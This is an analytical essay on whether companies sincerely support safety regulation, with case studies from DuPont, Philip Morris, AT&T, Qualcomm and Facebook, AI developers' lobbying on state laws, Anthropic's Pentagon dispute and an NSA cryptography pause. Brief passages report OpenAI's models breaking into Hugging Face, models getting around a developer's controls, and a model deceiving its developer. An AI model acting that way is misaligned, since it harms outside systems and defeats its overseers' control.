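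The phase-out was still risky. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away, and that a promising replacement for an electronics solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. But DuPont expected to earn more from the new chemicals than from the old ones. If those earnings covered the cost, its decision doesn't show that it would have paid anything to protect the ozone layer.

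DuPont's later conduct was mixed. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. In 1991 it urged the EPA to move faster. By then its substitutes were closer to market, but scientists had also published new measurements of ozone loss, so either could explain the change. DuPont also fought limits on HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to the ozone layer. It hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand with them, and it made the reasonable but self-serving argument that customers would otherwise keep using CFCs for longer.

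### Philip Morris and the FDA

In 1998 Mark Berlind, a lawyer at Philip Morris, recommended that the company stop opposing FDA regulation of cigarettes and start campaigning for it. Anne Landman, on the website PRWatch, reprints part of his memo, in which he wrote that regulation could "perpetuate the existing framework's philosophy" that adults may choose to accept the risks of smoking.

McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched the company's internal documents to find out why it sought regulation. Philip Morris believed that its bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. It hoped that regulation would make it look responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. UCSF (2005), the university where Malone worked, also reported that the files included company market research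 in which 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

*Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes what each side gained from the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which Philip Morris supported. The law let the FDA regulate marketing and reduce nicotine, required large graphic warnings, and gave states back their power over cigarette advertising. But the FDA could not ban cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero, and states could no longer set most product standards. New products needed approval but those on sale by 15 February 2007 did not, which favoured Philip Morris because it had the best-selling brands. The law banned strawberry and chocolate flavours but exempted menthol.

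One clause bore directly on the company's motives for supporting the bill. It barred manufacturers from telling consumers anything that might make them think the FDA endorsed a product or that regulation made it less harmful. In his letter endorsing the bill, the chief executive of Philip Morris's parent company expressed free-speech "reservations" about provisions of this kind. Glantz and colleagues suspect he wanted to advertise cigarettes as FDA-regulated. He may have had a real constitutional concern, but the clause also threatened one of the benefits the company's market research had identified.

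Based on the documents, hedging is by far the best explanation for Philip Morris's support. That doesn't make the law a bad one, since many health organisations supported it too, for their own reasons.

### How developers lobbied on SB 53

On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, set out the company's objections to SB 53 in a letter to Governor Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to work with a federal testing centre, so under its own proposal it would have complied with California's law without doing anything new.

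The request was partly reasonable, because the European code is in some ways more demanding than SB 53. But either the code or a voluntary testing agreement would have been enough on its own, and a testing agreement need not require a company to publish anything. The final law contains a much narrower version, which lets federal rules replace only California's incident reports.

Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* names Meta and OpenAI among the largest and most vocal opponents of SB 53. The trade association CCIA opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Legislators made large changes "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several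 kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept risk assessments for internal models confidential.

Outsiders can't tell which company asked for which change. San Francisco Public Press investigated the lobbying and requested records of legislators' contacts with industry, but officials declined to release them.

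Anthropic (2025) was the only major developer to endorse SB 53 before the final votes, doing so on 8 September. It said it would prefer federal rules but "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". The version without audits was dated 5 September, which makes the timing of the endorsement less impressive than it looks. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published that December, praised the law for preserving flexibility in how developers carry out their safety measures. Critics see that flexibility as the law's main weakness.

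San Francisco Public Press found that Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, but the sum doesn't show whether it was trying to strengthen the bill or weaken it. Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 are stronger evidence that it has sought weaker bills. In July 2024 it asked Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, to drop a proposed state agency and most of the state's power to act before harm occurred. After he amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. A sincere company might have made the same requests because it feared that officials would write poor technical rules, but the requests also reduced the risk that the state would interfere with Anthropic's own models.

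OpenAI supported SB 53 only once it was fairly clear that the bill would pass, according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*. By then its support could no longer affect whether California had a law, and it had nothing to gain by opposing one.

### What changed in the RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it. She had until the end of 2025 to act, and New York's governors can use that time to negotiate "chapter amendments" with a bill's sponsors in private. The rewrite was 455 lines long, more than twice the length of the original, and San Francisco Public Press estimates that the rewrite's industry-friendly provisions match SB 53's text by about 95 percent.

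| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| Theft of a model's weights | Report within 72 hours | Report only if it causes death or injury |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers may not release them | No ban |
| Companies with the main duties | Those with high training costs | Those with more than $500 million in revenue |
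| Harm from the federal government's lawful activities | No exemption | Exempt |
| Start date | March 2026 | January 2027 |

The change to reporting undermines much of the law's value as a warning system. A model's weights are the numbers that make it work, and a thief can use them to remove its safeguards. If someone stole a model's weights in January and used them in an attack in June, the original act would have required the developer to tell the state within days of the theft. Under the amended act, the developer may not have to report it until someone is hurt. As in California, the main exception is for a model that deceives its developer. The sponsors presented the surviving 72-hour deadline as a victory over California's 15 days, but it now applies to far fewer events.

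The lower penalties probably matter less than the removal of the release ban, which was the one provision that could have stopped a developer from selling a model. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, even a $30 million penalty is only 0.06 percent of that revenue.

Andrew Gounardes, one of the act's sponsors, said that he felt a lot of pressure from venture capitalists and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on online ads in the weeks before her decision. But Hochul also raised nearly $250,000 at an event that Alex Bores, the act's other sponsor, co-hosted, so campaign money doesn't establish why she made that decision.

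In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Lehane said that OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the two governors. Lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their influence, and Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 over his work on SB 53, gave Politico a similar account, saying that OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

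Anthropic had no official position on the original RAISE Act when it passed, and its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law after Hochul secured changes to it.

### The liability bill and the audit law in Illinois

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic started on opposite sides. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for large-scale harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic lobbied to change or defeat the bill. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

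Such a shield removes one of the commercial reasons to be careful. In the earlier example of a developer that delays a release by eight weeks, the delay saved the company an expected $50 million in lawsuits and lost business. A shield would remove most of the savings from avoided lawsuits, so only a company that placed more value on safety itself would still delay. A careful developer could still want protection, because one unlucky accident might bankrupt it. But it could ask for an arrangement like that of American nuclear plant operators, whose liability is capped but who must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for victims.

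The bill would have given Anthropic the same protection as OpenAI, so Anthropic acted against its direct financial interest by opposing it. This is better evidence of sincerity than endorsing disclosure rules that it mostly followed already. However, opposing the bill also made OpenAI look bad, and Anthropic gave up little if the bill was unlikely to pass.

Anthropic backed SB 3261, which would have required safety and child-protection plans that auditors could check. SB 315 became law instead. Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, explains that SB 315 added the outside audit to elements of the California and New York laws. OpenAI endorsed the bill in May 2026, before it passed, and Anthropic also supported it.

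| Law | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Opposed it; asked for credit for other agreements; endorsed it when passage was likely | Endorsed it before the final votes but after the audits had gone |
| RAISE Act | Pressed for a text closer to SB 53; welcomed the result | Took no position on the original; welcomed the amended law |
| SB 315 | Endorsed it before passage, audits included | Backed another bill with audits, then SB 315 |

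OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits is the strongest sign that its position had changed. Calvin had expected the company to ask for a law like California's, without audits. He called its approach in Illinois "more like a deliberate reset", and his view carries some weight because he is a persistent critic of the company. But the audits are cheap for a company of OpenAI's size, start only in 2028, and leave each developer to write the policies that its auditor will check. Opposing them would probably have failed anyway, because the Illinois House was about to pass the bill unanimously.

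### Two strategies for state laws

Lehane calls OpenAI's plan "reverse federalism". Since Congress has not acted, the company wants several large states to pass matching laws that together work like a national standard. He told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were always going to regulate AI and that the only question was "what kind" of regulation. Meckling expects companies to hedge in almost exactly this situation. Lehane modelled the plan on data privacy, where technology lobbyists secure similar laws in many states. Privacy advocates dislike those laws because they generally prevent people from suing over violations.

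Lehane also gave a public reason, that government rules give people confidence in the technology. OpenAI could hold this view sincerely and still gain from it, as Philip Morris hoped to gain from FDA regulation. Unlike with Philip Morris, no internal documents have shown which motive matters more to OpenAI.

Anthropic says it wants each state to go further than the last. *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026) describes Anthropic's support for a Massachusetts proposal that would make leading developers hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk and let the attorney general enforce the duty. Fernandez said "we don't believe" transparency and self-reporting "are sufficient anymore". If Massachusetts adopts the proposal, Anthropic will have helped impose on itself a duty that none of the earlier laws contained in that form.

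Kennard's theory suggests a commercial motive for Anthropic too. Its voluntary policy already includes outside review, so compulsory evaluators may cost it less than they would cost its rivals. Gizmodo attributes some of Anthropic's positions on safety to marketing. The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October is harder to reconcile with its strategy in the states, because it would have overridden some state laws on outside evaluation, a subject on which Anthropic wanted Massachusetts to go further. The company may have considered this acceptable in return for duties that apply everywhere, but if it was committed to raising standards state by state, its first draft should have protected the states' power to set them.

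OpenAI went beyond supporting matching laws after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for behavior that could get past another company's security. It also asked for stronger protections against models getting around a developer's own controls. Both requirements would apply to the kind of work in which OpenAI's own failure occurred.

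A critic told Fortune (2026) that the extra costs could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from new competitors. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025, when it warned Newsom that large firms can absorb such costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The objection has less force against SB 53 than it would against a rule for every AI company, because few start-ups train models large enough for SB 53 to cover. The timing of OpenAI's request is a better reason for doubt, because several states were demanding explanations from the company and it badly needed to look cooperative.

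On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813 on independent risk assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Nair (2026) reports that all four were already waiting for Newsom's decision. OpenAI's support for AB 1405 is more interesting than its support for SB 813, because a company that wanted audits only for show would prefer lenient auditors.

### Tests for late supporters

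An endorsement is more informative if the company gives it while the rule could still fail. Anthropic backed SB 53 when Newsom might have vetoed it, as he had vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI also backed SB 315 before it passed, but that bill was never in much danger of failing. A Utah bill modelled on the New York and California laws offered a harder test in 2026. The White House told legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then stalled. A developer that publicly defended the bill after the White House objected would have risked angering an administration whose favour is worth a great deal.

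Support for a rule is also stronger evidence of commitment when the rule requires the supporter to do something new. Anthropic and OpenAI could endorse SB 53's requirement for published frameworks without changing much, because both already had them. Compulsory monitoring during training could slow OpenAI's research, so its August 2026 request for such monitoring would be stronger evidence if the company kept supporting the change after seeing the detailed wording. Observers can watch what its lobbyists do when legislators decide which models need monitoring, how quickly a developer must report, and whether an outsider may check the records.

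Finally, a supporter should want someone to enforce the rule. In 2015, six years after backing the tobacco act, Philip Morris joined other companies in suing the FDA over how it applied the act to changes in packaging. The suit was not frivolous, since a judge partly agreed with the companies, but it showed that Philip Morris had not become an ally of the regulator. A similar test for AI developers is whether they defend investigators' budgets and powers as well as the text of the law. Anthropic's support for enforcement by the Massachusetts attorney general does better on this test than its 2024 request to limit California's power to act before harm occurred. Any developer could also ask New York to restore the $30 million maximum penalty, since the change would cost the developer nothing unless it broke the law.

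## National-security arguments against and for safety limits

A company that wants to block or override a safety rule often tells officials that the rule would help a foreign rival. Companies in every industry make much the same argument, that a rule slows domestic companies while companies in a rival state, which don't have to follow it, gain ground, and that this makes the country less secure. Governments also make this argument, as the Justice Department did when it joined xAI's suit in Colorado.

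Any step in this argument can fail. A rule may cost money without delaying a product. If foreign companies copy American products, a delay in America may slow them down too. Or the rule may do more for security than the lost time would have, for example by keeping a model from helping terrorists. But the argument can still be true when it serves the interests of the company making it.

Three questions help to judge whether a company believes what it is saying:

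- Did it raise the danger only after the rule went against it?
- Does it use the danger to justify the exact exemption it wants, when a narrower one would be enough?
- Does it accept security duties that cost it money?

A developer might tell Congress that a month of audits will give China the lead in AI. If it believes this, it should worry even more about Chinese spies, because stealing a finished model would help a rival more than a month's delay would. A developer that pays for strong protection against theft is more believable than one that opposes both the audits and the protection.

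### The Defense Department and the break-up of AT&T

The Justice Department sued to break up AT&T in 1974 for monopolising telephone service and equipment. The trial began in early 1981. That spring the Defense Department asked the Justice Department to drop the case, arguing that one company could plan the network, and repair it after an attack, better than several could. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told senators that the military relied on AT&T's network to control its strategic forces.

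A similar argument had helped AT&T before. In 1949 the government sued to separate the company from Western Electric, its equipment maker, which also built missile systems. The Defense Secretary intervened with a letter supporting AT&T in 1953, and the 1956 settlement let the company keep Western Electric. A House subcommittee later found that AT&T had supplied much of the letter's text, which shows that an official's warning may not be independent of the company it helps.

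In 1981 the head of the antitrust division, William Baxter, refused to drop the case. AT&T settled in January 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies two years later. The settlement required those companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The Defense Department had identified a real coordination problem, but the government could solve it without preserving the monopoly.

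Critics of the AT&T break-up have a better argument about its long-run effects. The United States no longer has a large maker of mobile network equipment, while China has Huawei, and some people attribute this to the loss of AT&T's protected research budget. The link is uncertain because AT&T's former equipment business was still a world leader in the late 1990s and collapsed after a stock market boom.

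### Qualcomm and Huawei

Qualcomm sells chips for mobile phones and licenses the patents behind them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued it in January 2017 for refusing to sell chips to phone makers that had not bought a patent licence. Judge Lucy Koh ruled against the company in May 2019 and ordered it to change its licensing practices, including by offering patent licences to rival chipmakers.

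That July the Justice Department, with statements from the Defense and Energy Departments, asked an appeals court to suspend the order. They argued that Qualcomm would earn less from licences, spend less on research and lose ground to Huawei in 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks. The court suspended the main parts of the order in August, partly because the government was divided over the public interest. The security argument helped Qualcomm keep its business model during the appeal. A year later the court reversed Koh's decision on antitrust rather than security grounds, finding that Qualcomm had no duty to license its rivals and that the FTC had not proved harm to competition.

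Officials had made this argument before Qualcomm's defeat, which suggests that they were sincere. In March 2018, more than a year before Koh ruled, President Trump blocked another company's takeover of Qualcomm after officials warned that the buyer might cut research and let China lead in 5G. Qualcomm's own concern about Huawei is harder to credit. In August 2020, days before Qualcomm won its appeal, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was lobbying for permission to sell chips for Huawei's 5G phones. Qualcomm argued that foreign chipmakers would otherwise take the sales, and that those sales would have helped to pay for its research.

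### Facebook's warning about Chinese rivals

In April 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes at a Senate hearing. If senators asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to answer that American technology companies were a key asset and that breaking them up would strengthen Chinese companies. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's second-in-command, made the same point on television a year later. The FTC did not sue to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp until December 2020.

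Facebook therefore passes the test of timing, but only because it saw the threat coming. It does worse on the exemption, because if Chinese companies gain whenever an American one shrinks, its argument would protect every large American company from antitrust law, whatever it has done. The argument also doesn't explain why Instagram would compete less well with a Chinese app under a different owner. Despite its concern about China, Facebook tried for years to enter the Chinese market. In 2024, customers in China, mostly advertisers, provided about $18 billion of revenue to its parent, Meta, roughly a tenth of the total.

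Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, and the FTC appealed. Chinese competition mattered to his decision, though not for security reasons. He found that Meta no longer had a monopoly, largely because so many people had moved to YouTube and TikTok, which was then Chinese-owned. Meta was right that it had a strong Chinese competitor, but its claim that a break-up would endanger the country remains untested.

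### OpenAI's submission of March 2025

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It warned that China was catching up and asked for relief from state AI laws for developers that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, and for protection for training on copyrighted material without permission. Both measures would also save OpenAI money. If Chinese developers could use any data and American ones could not, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

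A month earlier, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled that a start-up infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on a rival's summaries of court decisions. He rejected the start-up's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. OpenAI was relying on the same defence against newspapers and authors. The timing of OpenAI's submission is poor evidence that it was a response to the ruling. On 6 February, five days before Bibas ruled, the White House had asked for comments by 15 March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also been warning about authoritarian AI since at least July 2024. And Bibas stressed that the start-up's tool was not generative AI, so the ruling was a bad sign for OpenAI rather than a defeat.

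OpenAI's copyright request is more revealing because it left out the option of paying authors. Congress could let developers train on any published work if they paid authors a set fee. American models would then learn from the same data as Chinese ones, which would satisfy a company that worried only about access. OpenAI could reply that the fee might be ruinous, but it could have asked for a low one. Security is a much weaker reason for free access to the data than for access itself.

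OpenAI gave up some business for security when it cut off access to its models from China in July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025 by barring companies with Chinese owners wherever they were based, which it said would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Both companies also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but that is weaker evidence that they will give up revenue for security, since chipmakers bear most of the cost and the controls hold back the developers' competitors.

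Good evidence supports the competition claim. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched, on several tests, one that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. In December 2026 a person familiar with American cryptography research cited estimates that Chinese models were about 90 days behind, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). A rule that delayed every American release by eight weeks could use up more than half of that lead.

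Few of the rules that OpenAI wanted to escape would slow American developers in their competition with Chinese ones. Complying with a disclosure law such as SB 53 takes staff time but need not delay a release. Chinese developers must also follow rules, including requirements to register public chatbots and test their content. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his main problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China. The argument about competition therefore has some force against a compulsory pause or a ban on releases, but very little against disclosure rules.

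The White House gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. Its July 2025 plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, and an executive order followed in December. In its March 2026 framework, the administration took the view that training on copyrighted material was lawful but left the question to the courts.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the federal government cited national security in demanding that Anthropic loosen the limits on its AI model, Claude, and Anthropic refused. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.) American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over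 two years. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

Anthropic gave up most of its safety limits for the Pentagon. Its policy for the department already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to officials that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

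Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

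Within days, at least ten agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services, began to end their use of Claude. A partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. The company told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". As a plaintiff, it had a strong incentive to emphasize its losses, and an early injunction prevented many of them.

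Anthropic's rivals agreed to the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It said that its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, and that it would enforce these limits with its own technical controls. After criticism, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and added more explicit wording on surveillance. Whether OpenAI secured the protection Anthropic wanted depends on whether its contract forbids anything that the law allows. A promise to follow existing surveillance law adds nothing to the "all lawful use" standard, and Amodei had complained that the law had gaps.

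### The rulings in San Francisco and Washington

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and a supply-chain designation | A separate order excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Who must pose the risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
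| First ruling | Blocked the measures, 26 March 2026 | Declined to suspend the order, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| What came next | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the undisputed evidence showed that the company could not reach a model once the military had installed it. Officials had praised Claude for two years while the limits were in force, and did not mention a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that "we are very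 close here" on a contract.

These findings are a good reason to doubt the government's security claim. The government raised it late and used it to justify a far wider ban than the concern required, since the Pentagon could have bought another model. Hegseth had also considered forcing Anthropic to supply the product he later called a danger. In court, the government retreated from Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists the government's assurances, including that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

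The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision to exclude Anthropic, because the company builds restrictions into Claude that had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The majority also cited a disagreement over an operation abroad, which had left officials unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term and not for its opinions.

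The Pentagon's best argument concerns future models. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, observed at the May hearing that the military would need a new model within months, and nobody could say what limits Anthropic would build into it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of something the military depends on. This concern is a sound reason to choose another supplier but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described a narrower threat.

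The full court had not announced a decision on a rehearing by 20 November, when Morse (2026) reviewed its record in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Together, the two rulings let Anthropic sell to civilian agencies but keep Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain. The commercial damage may spread further. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

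### What the refusal is evidence of

Losing the Pentagon agreement alone would have cost Anthropic too little to distinguish a company sincerely committed to safety from one pretending to be. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $14 billion in February 2026.

Hegseth's threat raised the price. Suppose Anthropic saw a 50 percent chance that he would carry it out and that this would cost $3 billion in revenue. Adding the $100 million, refusing had an expected cost of $1.6 billion. An imitator would have refused only if it expected to win at least that much new business by looking principled, or about 11 percent of its revenue. (The probability and the $3 billion are invented.)

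That is possible. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban, and Anthropic's sales were already growing very fast. The refusal probably also helped the company keep and recruit researchers, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. But Anthropic could not count on any of this when it refused. An imitator could also have made the safer choice of accepting the Pentagon's wording and announcing that its principles had survived.

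Anthropic's private record supports its public statements, unlike the tobacco and chemical companies' files. The government had to produce Amodei's emails, in which he defends the same two limits for the same reasons he gave in public. The emails went to an opponent in a negotiation, so they are less candid than an internal memo would be, but he could have used them to trade the limits away quietly. Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that it was willing to lose money to keep these two limits.

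The limits restrict what customers may do with a model. They don't govern how Anthropic trains or tests its models, or when it releases them. On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. It was keeping the limits under heavy pressure while giving up a commitment that might have hurt it far more to keep. The Pentagon dispute is therefore only weak evidence of whether Anthropic would delay a dangerous model.

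The limit on weapons may also be temporary, because Amodei based it mainly on Claude's unreliability, and better models could remove that reason. Anthropic would be keeping to its stated reason if it lifted the limit after publishing tests that outsiders can check. Lifting it without such tests, to settle the case, would make its refusal look more like bargaining.

### The request to pause cryptography research

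In 2026 the government also asked developers to do less research. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet and reported them to the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States and helps protect its systems, then asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it.

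A Reuters story carried by Geo News and based on two unnamed sources reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all complied. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) is less sure that every company complied. He writes that intelligence officials feared China might steal the research.

The companies' public response was more guarded. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards against the use of their models to attack common forms of encryption. But they cited a cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries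 from making similar discoveries".

The companies were making the familiar argument about foreign rivals, this time against a security agency. They made it publicly only after the request, and it supports the freedom they want. They still do better here than OpenAI did in its 2025 submission, because they had apparently stopped work while they disagreed. Their objection also has independent support from Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, who told Reuters that foreign companies would continue the research and that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math".

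How much the companies gave up is unclear. According to one source, Anthropic lost nearly two months of research, which is a lot if Chinese models are 90 days behind. But finding flaws in encryption earns a developer little money directly, and the developer can restart the work when the agency allows. The pause also stayed secret for weeks, so the companies weren't trying to impress the public, but they may have been trying to please the government, which buys their models and can restrict their releases. Anthropic had an extra reason to appear cooperative while it was fighting the Pentagon in court.

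Still, both of Anthropic's responses are consistent with caring about misuse. It refused when officials wanted fewer limits on a model and apparently agreed when they wanted more caution. A company that only wanted the government's favour would have accepted both demands, and one that only wanted freedom from officials would have resisted both. Deference explains OpenAI's conduct more easily, since it also accepted the Pentagon's standard. Altman said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" and that the government was right to decide how companies do such work.

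The NSA is now considering firmer rules, including security clearances for researchers and a requirement to show the agency significant findings first. These rules would burden the companies more than a quiet pause, because many of their researchers are foreign citizens who might have to stop working on the subject. A developer that believes the rules would weaken American defences could propose a narrower version, such as reporting findings to the agency early and warning everyone else on a fixed date. That would address the danger of a leak and still require the developer to hand over its most valuable findings before publishing them.

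## Scoring companies and checking the scores

Judging each dispute separately makes it easy to excuse one company for conduct that would be held against another. Scoring every company on the same questions helps prevent this. Researchers already score companies this way on their voluntary AI commitments and on climate lobbying. Their methods are worth borrowing from, but none measures what a company gave up.

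### What companies published about their White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' wording. They answered the questions using what each company had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports, and gave the company a point for each yes. Two of the researchers each scored all 480 company-question pairs separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

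| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

Adobe's figure is probably a misprint, since the paper's group averages can be reproduced only if Adobe scored 50 percent. The paper also gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17 and 22.9 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment and none scored above 66.7 percent, so the average can't exceed 20.8 percent, and 17 percent must be the correct figure.

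The scores measure what companies have publicly documented, but only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and say little about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. OpenAI documented 25 of the 30 items, so if its documents are accurate, it fulfilled between 25 and 30. Apple documented four and could have fulfilled anywhere from four to 30. The scores therefore don't prove that OpenAI did more than Apple, although Apple's silence isn't reassuring.

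A company could also earn points without doing much. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments more closely.

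### The policy indicator in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to the subject of regulatory defeats. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The July 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. One indicator tracks how each company tried to shape safety laws, through its public statements, testimony, consultation replies and trade associations.

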